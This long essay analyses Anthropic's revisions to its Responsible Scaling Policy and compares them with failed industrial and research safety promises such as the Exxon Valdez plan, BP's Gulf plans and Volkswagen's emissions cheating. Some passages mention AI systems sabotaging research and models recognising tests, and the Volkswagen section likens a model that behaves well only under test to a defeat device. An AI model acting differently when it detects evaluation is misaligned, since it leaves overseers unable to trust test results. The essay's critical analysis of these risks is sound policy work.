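Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 security included requiring several people to approve access to model weights, allowing only trusted software on employees' computers, and planting fake weights to expose intruders. According to Karnofsky, the company focused heavily on limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Model weights are very large files, so such a limit gives the company time to notice a theft. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying one terabyte of weights would take more than eleven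 days.

On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote that defined which thieves ASL-3 security had to stop. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The standard therefore no longer covered a skilled employee who stole the model weights for his own reasons.

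Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the company's reasons in its changelog. The weapons danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. Only a few employees could steal a model. The concern with automated AI research was sabotage by the AI system itself, which would not require theft.

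This argument is coherent, though a thief who published the weights could also give many people an unguarded model. The timing makes the change harder to assess. A company that finds its security inadequate can improve it or lower the standard, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has lowered a standard or corrected one that was too broad.

Karnofsky recalls that Anthropic's staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security was meant to achieve. Some thought it should prevent a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing the model weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought such employees were out of scope, and he believes Anthropic would probably have met that easier standard even without the limits on outgoing data. Those limits, the company's most prominent security measure, were therefore not enough for the first standard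 and probably unnecessary for the second. He also worries that the focus on model weights took effort away from duller improvements that would have made the whole company more secure.

Chayes and Chayes found that unclear wording made it hard to say whether a state had broken a treaty. Unclear wording also makes it hard to say whether Anthropic broke its ASL-3 security promise, but in this case Anthropic both wrote the promise and chose how to interpret it.

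### Safeguards for the highest levels

Anthropic had never fully defined ASL-4 and ASL-5, but Karnofsky says its staff generally understood that these levels would require protecting the weights from state-backed thieves, and perhaps stopping states from jailbreaking the models. In February 2026, he reported that the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then unless Anthropic paused development, possibly for years, or restricted its models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

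The research institute RAND has published a scale for the security of model weights. A developer at the highest level, SL5, could stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable hackers. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. That judgement shows how hard the problem is, but not whether ASL-4 was impossible. For its most demanding thresholds, Anthropic now recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at SL4, one level lower. The case against promising SL4 rests more on Karnofsky's judgement about time and cost than on RAND's about SL5.

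Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to comply with it easily. It rejected that option because a loose definition would have undermined the policy's intention, and instead withdrew the promise in version 3.0.

Karnofsky, a leading promoter of these policies, has acknowledged that from the start he thought no company could secure its weights against states if very powerful AI arrived soon. He supported this demanding requirement anyway, because he wanted people to agree that such security was desirable and start working towards it. He also assumed that companies knew better than he did what they could achieve and would object to anything they couldn't. If neither the technology nor the regulation arrived, he hoped people would eventually figure something out.

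### How an impossible requirement affects the judgement of risk

Karnofsky's main argument for the change is that the old policy made it harder to assess risks honestly. The pressure builds up in several steps:

1. A company promises a safeguard that it cannot build in time.
2. If it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, it must therefore pause or slow down, which could damage it severely.
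3. The evidence is ambiguous, so its staff can make a respectable case that the model hasn't crossed.
4. Since outsiders would find the evidence ambiguous too, a pause might persuade nobody else to act, and competitors would carry on.
5. The staff therefore have strong reasons to conclude that the model is below the threshold, or that the safeguards are nearly good enough.

Karnofsky says he felt this pressure at Anthropic, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result.

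A simple calculation shows how the pressure could change a conclusion without anyone lying. Let p be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold. Let a be the harm from missing a real crossing, b the harm from a false alarm, and K the cost to the company of declaring a crossing at all. Declaring one is worthwhile for the company if

p · a > (1 − p) · b + K, or p > (b + K) / (a + b)

Suppose a and b are both 1. If K is zero, the company declares a crossing once p, the probability that one has occurred, exceeds 50%. If K is 0.6, it waits until p exceeds 80%, and if K is 1 or more, no evidence is strong enough. Raising K from zero to 0.6 therefore changes the company's answer only when p is between 50% and 80%. Anthropic's biology results were ambiguous in this way.

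An episode from February 2026 fits this account. An earlier threshold for automated research, called AI R&D-4, required Anthropic only to identify the main risks from models with goals of their own and explain how it had dealt with them. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold, but conceded that this was increasingly hard to establish and that its assessment was more subjective than it would have liked, so it wrote the explanation anyway. Anthropic could more easily act as if the model might have crossed the threshold because doing so meant writing a long document instead of pausing.

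A company can reduce the pressure on its safety assessments by weakening the consequences of an unfavorable result or by giving the decision to people who wouldn't bear them. Anthropic mainly weakened the consequences. That should make its assessments more candid, but the consequences were also what gave the promise its force. An independent body with the power to decide would have kept them while removing most of the company's influence over the verdict. Karnofsky thought outside review was too new and too sensitive for Anthropic to depend on yet.

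He now thinks a company should choose public goals that are ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning they will still seem worth the effort if circumstances change. The misuse classifiers were ambitious and proved achievable, though he is unsure how beneficial they were compared with other uses of the same effort. ASL-3 security was either achievable or ambitious, depending on how one read it. The requirements for the highest levels were far from achievable.

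Karnofsky's test is a good way to choose goals that a company will meet. But it starts from what the company can do, while the old policy started from what would make the company's models safe. A company could meet every goal that passes the test and still release a model that is far too dangerous. Karnofsky accepts this, and has never believed that voluntary policies alone could reduce the risk to a very low level.

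### What Anthropic promises now

In version 3, Anthropic separates what it plans to do from what it thinks every developer should do.

| If AI systems can … | Anthropic plans to … | It recommends that every developer … |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
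| replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | extend similar protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | show the same for well-funded teams, probably with security around SL4 |
| fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | complete ambitious security projects, monitor its own AI development closely, and publish risk reports with outside review | show the same for state-backed attackers, and that even the CEO couldn't use the models to help cause a catastrophe |

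Anthropic will delay a model to meet the recommendations only in certain circumstances. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model (one that crosses its threshold for automated research), and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it believes it has lost its lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them, delaying if necessary. If a competitor has just one better safeguard, and Anthropic could copy it at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so but will not necessarily delay.

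These commitments don't cover what is probably the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and some have weak safeguards. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Karnofsky himself sees this part of the policy mainly as a statement of intentions, with little effect, good or bad.

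Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months. In it, the company has to assess whether its models have crossed the thresholds and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it considers its models dangerous, it has to say so, even if its competitors' models are equally dangerous. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report. When a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies are creating the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of Anthropic's investors, must approve it too.

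The reports are detailed. In August 2026, Anthropic divided its argument about misaligned models into eight main claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. One limitation it listed was that models might recognise tests more often than it believes. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR's response to one risk report in October questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. The reports should make this sort of public disagreement possible, but the policy does not require them to be good. Karnofsky is relying on conscientious employees and on outsiders comparing different companies' reports.

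### Results from the roadmap

Anthropic grades its own progress on the dated goals in its roadmap, and recorded at least three of them as met in 2026. Besides the jailbreak-finding system, it had begun two "moonshot" security projects by April, one of them a mock-up of a highly secure research environment. In March, it finished an internal report on how keeping user data for longer or shorter periods might improve its safeguards. It had promised to set a new goal within six weeks of the report or announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May, just within the six weeks, it announced that it would not set one, saying that a major project was already under way and a public deadline would add nothing.

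On the same day, Anthropic (2026) postponed the first phase of the moonshot work from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more general security improvements. This may have been the better use of their time. Anthropic had said it would try not to weaken goals simply because it couldn't achieve them, and it attributed this delay to a change of priorities. But it also reported that early discussions had left it sceptical about isolated networks, part of the missing technology the work was meant to explore. It doubted they would be feasible within the one or two years in which powerful AI might arrive. Other goals, including a set of policy proposals and the broad improvement in security, had target dates from July 2026 to July 2027.

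Missing a roadmap goal has milder consequences than breaking a promise to stop training. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews to be enough to keep people working, and he thinks realistic goals will motivate them better than impossible ones. The early results are compatible with this, but Anthropic chose the goals, can move the dates and decides when it has met them.

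### The threshold Anthropic declared in November 2026

If Karnofsky is right about the old policy, Anthropic should have become more willing to declare that it had crossed a threshold once declaring this no longer forced it to stop. A chance to check this came within nine months.

One way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI progress to reach twice its normal pace, probably because AI is doing much of the research. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that pace, one year would bring two normal years' progress, or an 81-fold gain (9²). Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, when it specified that a steady pace would not count even if progress would have slowed without AI. It acknowledged that the threshold had been difficult to put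 into practice.

METR warned that the near-doubling it had found in Anthropic's pace might apply only to well-specified tasks, Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to the filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

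The declaration supports Karnofsky's account. The old policy had a similar threshold, and he believed that declaring it crossed would have forced Anthropic into a pause or slowdown. Under the new policy, Anthropic made the declaration early, based on models it hadn't yet built. But the policy change may not be why. METR's findings had made it awkward to deny that the threshold had been crossed, and a company about to sell shares to the public has legal reasons to disclose its risks.

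The declaration also had limited consequences. Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a highly capable model. Since it based its decision on future models and judged that Mythos 5.2 fell short, it could argue that this requirement did not yet apply. At the end of November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though the policy did not require it to.

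### Did Anthropic break its promise?

On the policy's wording alone, Anthropic withdrew a promise before having to keep it. It had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might loosen important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It also changed the rules before declaring any model to be over the thresholds for the highest levels, so it never trained or released a model that, by its own assessment, required ASL-4 safeguards it didn't have.

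Many people had understood the policy as something firmer. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the AI companies' approach to safety, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later changed its mind. When he complained that Anthropic had broken a vaguer promise not to advance AI capabilities, they replied that the scaling policy, by contrast, was an explicit commitment he should hold them to. Habryka does not accuse Karnofsky of describing the policy this way, and considers his statements clear and consistent. But he argues that a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the conditions whenever it no longer wants to pause. He thinks Anthropic should have described the policy as an internal plan, published for transparency.

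Another critic says that people made career decisions because of the promise, expecting Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more but not to remove the if-then commitments. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and suspects there is some truth in these complaints. But he is surprised by how few critics have specified who promised what, and to whom. He also denies that Anthropic could change the policy at will, since he began pressing for the new version in February 2025 and needed a year to get it.

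Anthropic could have abandoned the commitment more openly. In 2023, METR suggested wording for an escape clause that would let a developer continue if its competitors were creating unacceptable risks. The developer would first have to exhaust other remedies, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic rewrote its policy instead. Karnofsky argues that such an announcement would have alarmed nobody, given how ambiguous the evidence was, and would have taught other companies that they could drop commitments that became inconvenient. He also says the risk from Anthropic's models was not high at the time, so the suggested wording would have been inaccurate.

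Anthropic probably did not break the policy as written. But it went back on something that it had called a public commitment nine months earlier, and that its employees had encouraged at least one critic to rely on. This matters even if the revision was wise, because people had acted on the promise before Anthropic changed it, as in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example.

How much protection the public lost depends on whether Anthropic would have kept the promise. Karnofsky does not believe that such a policy would have made any leading developer slow down significantly on its own. If he is right, Anthropic was already unlikely to hold back, and version 3 mainly made this visible. One commentator who welcomed the new approach agreed that unilateral if-then commitments had turned out badly. Other critics think that even a doubtful promise had some value because it meant at least one company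 had accepted that it should prove its models safe. Without that example, the industry may come to regard proceeding without proof as normal. A company that recommends rules it won't follow alone may also find it harder to persuade others to follow them.

The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included version 3 in a list of actions that made him doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including aggressive biological filters and a delay to the Mythos model, and Mowshowitz agreed that these had cost the company a good deal. The decisions are evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices for safety, but they don't show what it would do if keeping a promise required it to stop for years.

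Karnofsky concedes that governments can't leave this problem to the companies. Some of his critics agree and are angry mainly because Anthropic doesn't say so more loudly. They argue that if competition is forcing the company to give up commitments it once thought necessary, it should tell the public so at every opportunity and call for a pause that would bind everyone.

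## Industrial and research promises whose technology did not arrive

Anthropic withdrew its promise before any of its models, in its own judgement, needed safeguards it didn't have. In older industries, the missing technology has sometimes been needed while the promise was still in force, and official inquiries and courts have then determined how far the promise could be relied on.

### Alyeska's plan for a large oil spill

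The Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, a consortium of oil companies, runs the trans-Alaska pipeline and the terminal at Valdez where tankers load its crude oil. State law required the company to have an oil spill plan, and the version Alaska approved in 1987 included a scenario for a 200,000-barrel spill in Prince William Sound, which every tanker from Valdez has to cross. According to *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, a report to the president (Skinner and Reilly, 1989), the scenario assumed that responders would recover about half the oil at sea, either immediately or later. Alaskan officials thought Alyeska had promised more. A state chart reprinted by the Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990) shows all of a 240,000-barrel spill being recovered within 72 hours under the plan.

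Responders contain spilled oil with floating barriers called booms and collect it with skimmers. Both work on small spills in calm water. In 1977, state reviewers wanted about 60,000 feet of boom for the port and 80,000 more at sites around the sound. Alyeska refused to buy more than 11,000 feet, which it had already assigned to three different jobs. In 1982 Dan Lawn, a state inspector, wrote that the company's answers probably satisfied the regulations on paper, but that its listed recovery rates were 80 percent too high, judging by its actual spills. The state approved the plan anyway. Two years later James Woodle, who ran marine operations at the terminal, warned Alyeska's president of "serious doubt" that the company could clean up even a medium-sized spill, and Alyeska dismissed him within hours.

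The company did hold drills, including one in November 1986 that used floating oranges in place of oil. One official judged the result acceptable, though not by a wide margin, and asked for another drill with a substance that would drift more like oil.

Many people relied on the plan. The commission traces Alaska's and Congress's approval of the pipeline in the early 1970s to promises of this kind. The mayor of the coastal town of Homer told the commission that when fishermen objected to a terminal at Valdez, the industry showed them a plan and told them they were protected. He also recalled an Alyeska engineer admitting, under pressure, that nobody could have protected the beaches from a major spill. The federal government had no equipment for even a moderate spill and had never checked whether the industry had any.

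Exxon, one of Alyeska's owners, told the state in 1982 that Alyeska's plan would be enough for most tanker spills but that Exxon's own team would probably manage the response to a major one. Skinner and Reilly found that the general plan for that team contained nothing specific to Prince William Sound and listed almost no equipment. Alyeska's plan had no procedure for handing the response over to Exxon. Each company could point to the other's plan, but neither had the means to deal with a spill as large as the one that occurred.

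On 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef and lost about 258,000 barrels of oil. Responders recovered about 3,000 barrels, or just over 1%, in the first 72 hours. Then a storm scattered the oil, which eventually reached 1,244 miles of coast. By early April, responders had laid 66,000 feet of boom around a single salmon hatchery, six times as much as Alyeska had been willing to buy for the whole port in 1977. The lost oil was worth $3.4 million. The clean-up in 1989 alone cost about $1.85 billion, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1990), a letter to Alyeska.

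### Neglect or inability?

Alyeska had been negligent. Under its scenario, a barge with the clean-up equipment would reach a spill within five hours, but on the night of the spill the barge was not loaded, and the crew took ten hours to load and prepare it. The NTSB still concluded that the delay had no material effect on the clean-up, because the spill was so large. *Coast Guard* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, likewise found that existing technology was inadequate for a spill of that size.

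The Alaska Oil Spill Commission was more hopeful. It argued that the methods reviewers had proposed in 1976 would have significantly improved the clean-up, and that a good plan, well carried out, might have kept the oil from ever reaching the shore. The two bodies were answering somewhat different questions. The NTSB considered one late barge, while the commission had in mind several times as much equipment, stationed around the sound and used during three calm days. More equipment would surely have caught more oil, but nobody had shown that any amount could catch most of a spill this large.

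Two weeks after the accident, Alaska's governor gave Alyeska 38 days to set up a system that could handle another spill like it. The company produced one, though no comparable spill has tested it since. With money and under pressure, Alyeska could evidently provide much of what it had refused for twelve years, but people still had no agreed way to tell how much was enough. In *How Alaskans reimagined oil spill prevention and response*, published by PWSRCAC, the citizens' council that oversees the industry in the sound, a former BP lawyer recalls that the fishing fleet wanted ten times as much equipment and the industry wanted half.

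Alyeska's former president defended the old plan as a good one for the likeliest spill, of one or two thousand barrels. In 1986 the company had estimated that a 200,000-barrel spill would happen once in 241 years on average. That sounds remote, but if such spills strike at random, the chance of at least one in t years is

1 − e^(−t/241)

which is about 5% over the pipeline's first twelve years and 12% over thirty. Even on the company's own figure, then, the case it had set aside was one that many people working at the terminal had a fair chance of seeing.

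The state could have rejected the plan. Bill Ross, who led Alaska's environmental agency in the mid-1980s, said that the only real sanction was to shut down the pipeline, which carried a quarter of US oil production, and that he never considered it. The people judging the safeguard had a strong reason to find it good enough, as was also true under Anthropic's old policy.

### The Gulf of Mexico plans

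After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required companies to plan for a worst-case discharge. In its plans, BP allowed for a blowout of 162,000 barrels a day at the well that the rig *Deepwater Horizon* was drilling in 2010, nearly three times the rate at which oil eventually escaped. BP claimed that it could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day across the Gulf with standard technology, so that even the worst spill would do little harm to fisheries and wildlife. The wildlife it listed included walruses, which don't live in the Gulf, because BP and other companies had copied passages from old plans for the Arctic.

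The more important gap was in BP's ability to seal the well at the seabed. The well's last line of defence was a blowout preventer, a stack of valves meant to seal it in an emergency. If that failed, BP could drill a second well to intercept the first, which takes months. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes the presidential commission's staff as saying that, apart from this, BP had "no available, tested technique to stop a deepwater blowout".

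The government had accepted BP's plans and depended on the company to carry them out. The federal agency responsible for offshore drilling had at most four or five employees in Houston overseeing BP's attempts to stop the leak, and one of them compared the experience to standing in a hurricane. Fishermen and coastal businesses also relied on the plans, though most had not read them.

The blowout on 20 April 2010 killed eleven workers. Engineers tried a series of improvised devices, and the oil stopped flowing on 15 July. The government estimated that about 4.9 million barrels had escaped and that skimmers had collected around 3% of the oil, or roughly 150,000 barrels, in nearly three months. BP had claimed it could recover more than three times that amount in a day. By 2018 BP put its total costs at more than $65 billion.

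| | Before the accident | In the event |
|---|---|---|
| *Exxon Valdez*: equipment barge reaches the ship | 5 hours | 12 to 15 hours (the official accounts differ) |
| *Exxon Valdez*: oil recovered in 72 hours | 240,000 barrels, as the state understood the plan | about 3,000 barrels |
| *Deepwater Horizon*: oil recovered at sea | nearly 500,000 barrels a day | about 150,000 barrels skimmed in total |

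The figures for the Gulf are not quite comparable. A claimed recovery rate is how much liquid the equipment could take in if it sat in thick oil all day, while a slick at sea is thin, patchy and moving. But this was well known, and it makes total equipment capacity a poor forecast of what a clean-up will achieve.

BP's planners also had a long record of apparent success. According to the Coast Guard's review, the response system set up in 1990 had dealt effectively with about 1,500 spills a year. None of these spills had tested whether anyone could control an open well in deep water. Likewise, if an AI company's security has stopped thousands of ordinary criminals, that is weak evidence that it would stop a state.

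### Fantasy documents

Before the Gulf spill, the sociologist Lee Clarke had called such plans "fantasy documents". In *Mission Improbable* (1999) he used the term for plans that promise more than organisations can deliver, for disasters they have little or no experience of. On a research trip to Valdez, he had found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. In a piece for the University of Chicago Press, he recalls telling a former oil worker that the plans he had seen "read like fantasy documents".

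According to Guillén's (2001) review of the book, Clarke thinks organisations that run something dangerous write such plans because they have to reassure regulators, courts and neighbours. They cannot calculate what would happen in a disaster that has hardly ever occurred, so they treat it as a larger version of one they know. Electricity companies, for example, based their plans for nuclear accidents on what had worked when they restored power after storms. The comparison lets managers describe an unknown as a risk and declare it acceptable. Clarke attributes the plans to conflicts among regulators, local governments, consultants and protest groups, all of whom demand a plan, rather than to a conspiracy by executives. His examples include the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which led members of Congress to ask who would be left to write letters.

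The term "fantasy document" is more than an insult only if it can be applied to a plan before the plan fails. Grist (2010) applied it to BP in May 2010, in the introduction to an interview with Clarke, when the well was already leaking. In Alaska, the plan's flaws could be identified in advance. Seven years before the accident, Lawn compared the plan's recovery rates with the company's actual performance, and anyone with both sets of figures could have done the same. In the Gulf, a regulator could have asked where BP had tested its method of capping a deepwater well.

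Critics are easy to find after a disaster, though, and experts had disagreed about Alyeska's plan. The Coast Guard's commander in Alaska called the first version "well thought out and quite good". To show that Clarke's signs predict failure, someone would have to score many plans beforehand and then see which ones worked. His dozen or so cases can't show this, although he does discuss several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the damage. His account fits Alyeska closely and explains why so many people accepted the plan, but it is still untested as a general theory.

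Guillén mainly criticises Clarke for wavering on whether fantasy documents do any harm. In some places they seem to have no effect on how an organisation runs, and in others they make it less vigilant. Guillén suspects the second view is right, and Skinner and Reilly thought that the plans in Alaska had arguably reinforced "a dangerous complacency". The terminal's history is compatible with this view. By Woodle's account, the number of people on a shift fell from 18 to between eight and ten in about two years, and those who remained had to fight spills as well as load tankers. But cost-cutting and a long run without a major accident would explain the cuts just as well, so it is unclear how much the plans contributed.

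An AI developer's safety framework would belong in Clarke's category if it claimed to protect against a danger based on experience with much milder ones. When Anthropic withdrew its ASL-4 promise, the public lost a commitment but was not falsely reassured.

### Spent nuclear fuel

Used reactor fuel stays dangerously radioactive for many thousands of years. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, the US Department of Energy signed contracts with power companies to start taking their used fuel by 31 January 1998. The companies paid a fee of a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity and passed it on to their customers.

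No country had a repository when the government made this promise. The general method, sealing the fuel in durable containers and burying it deep in stable rock, was reasonably clear. The hard scientific part was showing that a particular site would keep water away from the containers, and radioactive material away from people, for up to a million years.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, relied on the promise more than anyone. In the 1970s it said it would not continue licensing them without reasonable confidence that the waste could be disposed of safely. In 1984 it formally declared that confidence and forecast a repository by 2007 to 2009, about 24 years away. In 1990 it changed the forecast to the first quarter of the twenty-first century, up to 35 years away. In 2010 it stopped giving a date and predicted a repository "when necessary". Throughout this period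 it issued and renewed reactor licences on the expectation that another part of the government would deliver the repository.

In *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), a federal appeals court in Washington threw out the commission's 2010 decision. The judges found that the commission had not examined the environmental effects of never building a repository, and had looked too superficially at leaks and fires in the pools where reactors store their spent fuel. The commission stopped issuing final reactor licences for about two years while it studied the fallback, which was to store the fuel on the surface indefinitely.

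Politics probably accounts for most of the delay, and science for some of it. In 1987, Congress told the Department of Energy to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the state fought the choice for decades. The department applied for a licence in 2008, ten years after it should have begun taking fuel. The Obama administration then abandoned the project, and Congress's auditors concluded in 2011 that it had done so for policy reasons rather than technical or safety ones. The regulator's own staff later found that the design met most of the technical requirements. Physics also seems unlikely to be the main obstacle because the United States has buried long-lived waste from its weapons programme in a salt bed in New Mexico since 1999, and Finland has built a deep repository for spent fuel in a municipality that agreed to have it.

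The power companies sued the government for the cost of storing fuel it should have taken, and won. By 2021 the government had paid them about $9 billion, and the total has since passed $10 billion. The money comes from taxpayers, not from the fund that electricity customers paid into. The fuel remains at more than 70 sites, mostly in pools and steel-and-concrete casks. This storage has been a workable fallback so far, which is largely why nobody has been forced to solve the problem.

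The power companies had signed contracts with the government and could collect damages when it broke them. That put them in a much stronger position than anyone who relied on Anthropic's early scaling policy, which also counted on government help.

### Volkswagen's diesel engines

A company that can't meet a standard at an acceptable price may also pretend to meet it. Volkswagen sold its diesel cars in the United States as clean and falsely certified that they met American limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help form smog. When it pleaded guilty in 2017, the company admitted that supervisors had realised around 2006 that they couldn't design a diesel engine that would both meet the new limits and attract enough American customers. The technology to clean the exhaust existed, but it added cost, took up space or wore out parts of the car.

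Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed of the car and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators used the laboratory results to approve the cars, and buyers trusted that approval.

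The deception lasted for years and came to light because researchers tested cars on ordinary roads instead of in the laboratory. In 2014, a team at West Virginia University published measurements taken with portable instruments carried in the cars. Two Volkswagens far exceeded the limits, while a BMW generally stayed within them. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted the fraud to American regulators. It had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide, and fines, repairs and compensation have cost it more than €30 billion.

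An AI model that behaves well because it recognises a test resembles Volkswagen's software, but Volkswagen's engineers built the deception on purpose, while a model may acquire the ability to recognise tests without its developer wanting it. In both cases, test results become weaker evidence of behaviour outside the test. Volkswagen's software recognised practically every official test, so regulators would have learned nothing about emissions on the road from more clean laboratory results. The remedy also applies to AI to some extent, because evaluators can study how a model behaves in real use if the developer gives them access.

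Alyeska's managers might have believed in their oil spill plan, while Volkswagen's engineers knew that their software cheated on emissions tests. Both companies had satisfied their regulators' procedures, which is why evidence from outside those procedures was so valuable.

### An HIV vaccine and fusion power

Research promises fail for more innocent reasons than industrial ones. On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, and said she hoped a vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. People often misremember this as a promise of a finished vaccine by 1986. The first American trial in humans began in 1987, only about a year later than she had hoped.

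The HIV vaccine did not arrive, although scientists had identified the virus and could grow it in the laboratory. For earlier diseases, those steps had been most of the work of developing a vaccine. Vaccines against measles or smallpox imitate an infection from which most people recover and are then immune. Almost no one's immune system clears HIV, so researchers had no natural recovery to imitate. The virus also mutates very quickly and hides its genes inside the patient's own cells. Little of this was clear in April 1984. The best result in a large trial, reported by researchers in Thailand in 2009, was a 31% reduction in infections (95% confidence interval about 1% to 52%). Another large trial failed in 2023.

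Patients and their families were the most likely to take hope from Heckler's forecast. Nobody has established what they or anyone else lost by relying on it. Research on treatment continued, and combinations of drugs cut deaths sharply from 1996. The first part of her forecast depended on organisation and was nearly right, but what people read into it depended on discoveries, which could not be predicted from the scientists' recent success.

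Fusion power has a reputation for always being thirty years away. A fusion reactor would produce energy by forcing hydrogen nuclei together at more than a hundred million degrees. In 1976, the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan with five possible programmes for building a demonstration power plant. With the greatest effort that researchers could usefully absorb, the plant would run in 1990. Three slower programmes would reach that point in 1993, 1998 and 2005, and if spending stayed at about its late-1970s level, the plant would never be built.

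Congress endorsed the goal in 1980 and called for a demonstration plant around the end of the century, but it did not provide the money. From the 1980s, American spending on fusion was below even the lowest of the plan's five cases. The plan's forecast for that lowest case, the closest to what happened, was "never", so the plan was not wrong on its own terms. People who later quoted the dates without the budgets made a conditional forecast look like a broken promise.

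This doesn't show that the money would have been enough. No one in 1976 knew how to keep fusion fuel hot and dense enough for long enough, and the fuel turned out to lose heat faster than many researchers had hoped. ITER, a large experimental reactor under construction in France, is backed by seven governments. Its partners first planned to switch it on in 2016 but now expect research to begin in 2034. Much of the delay comes from the difficulty of managing seven partners, but it still suggests that a fully funded American programme would have missed some of its dates too.

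OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly went short as well, but of computing power that the company itself controlled.

### The planning fallacy

Sincere people also underestimate how long their own work will take, even when funding is not withheld and nothing remains to be discovered. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the planning fallacy in the 1970s. In the best-known experiment, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to need 34 days, or 49 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took 55 days on average, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted.

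The same researchers later asked students for dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish a project. If the students had judged their uncertainty well, 50% of them would have finished by the first date, 75% by the second and 99% by the third.

| How sure the students were | Share who finished by then |
|---|---|
| 50% | 13% |
| 75% | 19% |
| 99% | 45% |

More than half therefore missed a date they had been almost certain they would meet. Asking a developer for a cautious deadline may not help much if its staff make the same kind of error.

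The students knew they had missed deadlines before. But when they made a new prediction, they mostly imagined the steps of the task ahead, and they explained earlier delays as one-off bad luck. When the researchers made them connect their past experience with the present task, the bias largely disappeared. People who predicted when somebody else would finish were also less optimistic, and if anything too pessimistic. An outsider with a record of similar projects may therefore predict the completion date more accurately than the people doing the work.

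On average, the students took 1.6 times as long to finish their theses as they had predicted. At that ratio, the four years that OpenAI gave itself in 2023 would become about six and a half. The comparison is limited because a thesis is a small task that thousands of students have completed, and its author has little to gain from announcing an early date. The ratio also comes from work that people knew how to finish. A record of past research promises would have to include the HIV vaccine, which has no completion date to include in an average.

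## When deadlines and penalties produced the missing technology

Nobody was penalized when the HIV vaccine and the fusion plant failed to arrive. In 1970, however, the US Congress gave carmakers a deadline for cleaning up their exhausts and backed it with penalties, although nobody yet knew how to meet it. Congress eventually got most of what it wanted. This approach, called technology forcing, sets a requirement that existing technology cannot meet so that industry must develop technology that can. It has failed at least as conspicuously in other cases, and companies can't withdraw a legal requirement as they can a voluntary promise. But its successes are the best evidence that a deadline for something not yet possible can be worth having.

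### The Clean Air Act of 1970

Regulators had previously waited for the technology. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) reports that in the 1950s, lawyers for Los Angeles County told Kenneth Hahn, an elected supervisor, that he couldn't require emission controls on cars until somebody was selling a satisfactory device. This gave carmakers little reason to develop one. The Air & Waste Management Association (2009) recounts that independent inventors later produced four devices, but carmakers used none of them. They brought out their own surprisingly quickly, and many of the inventors left the field.

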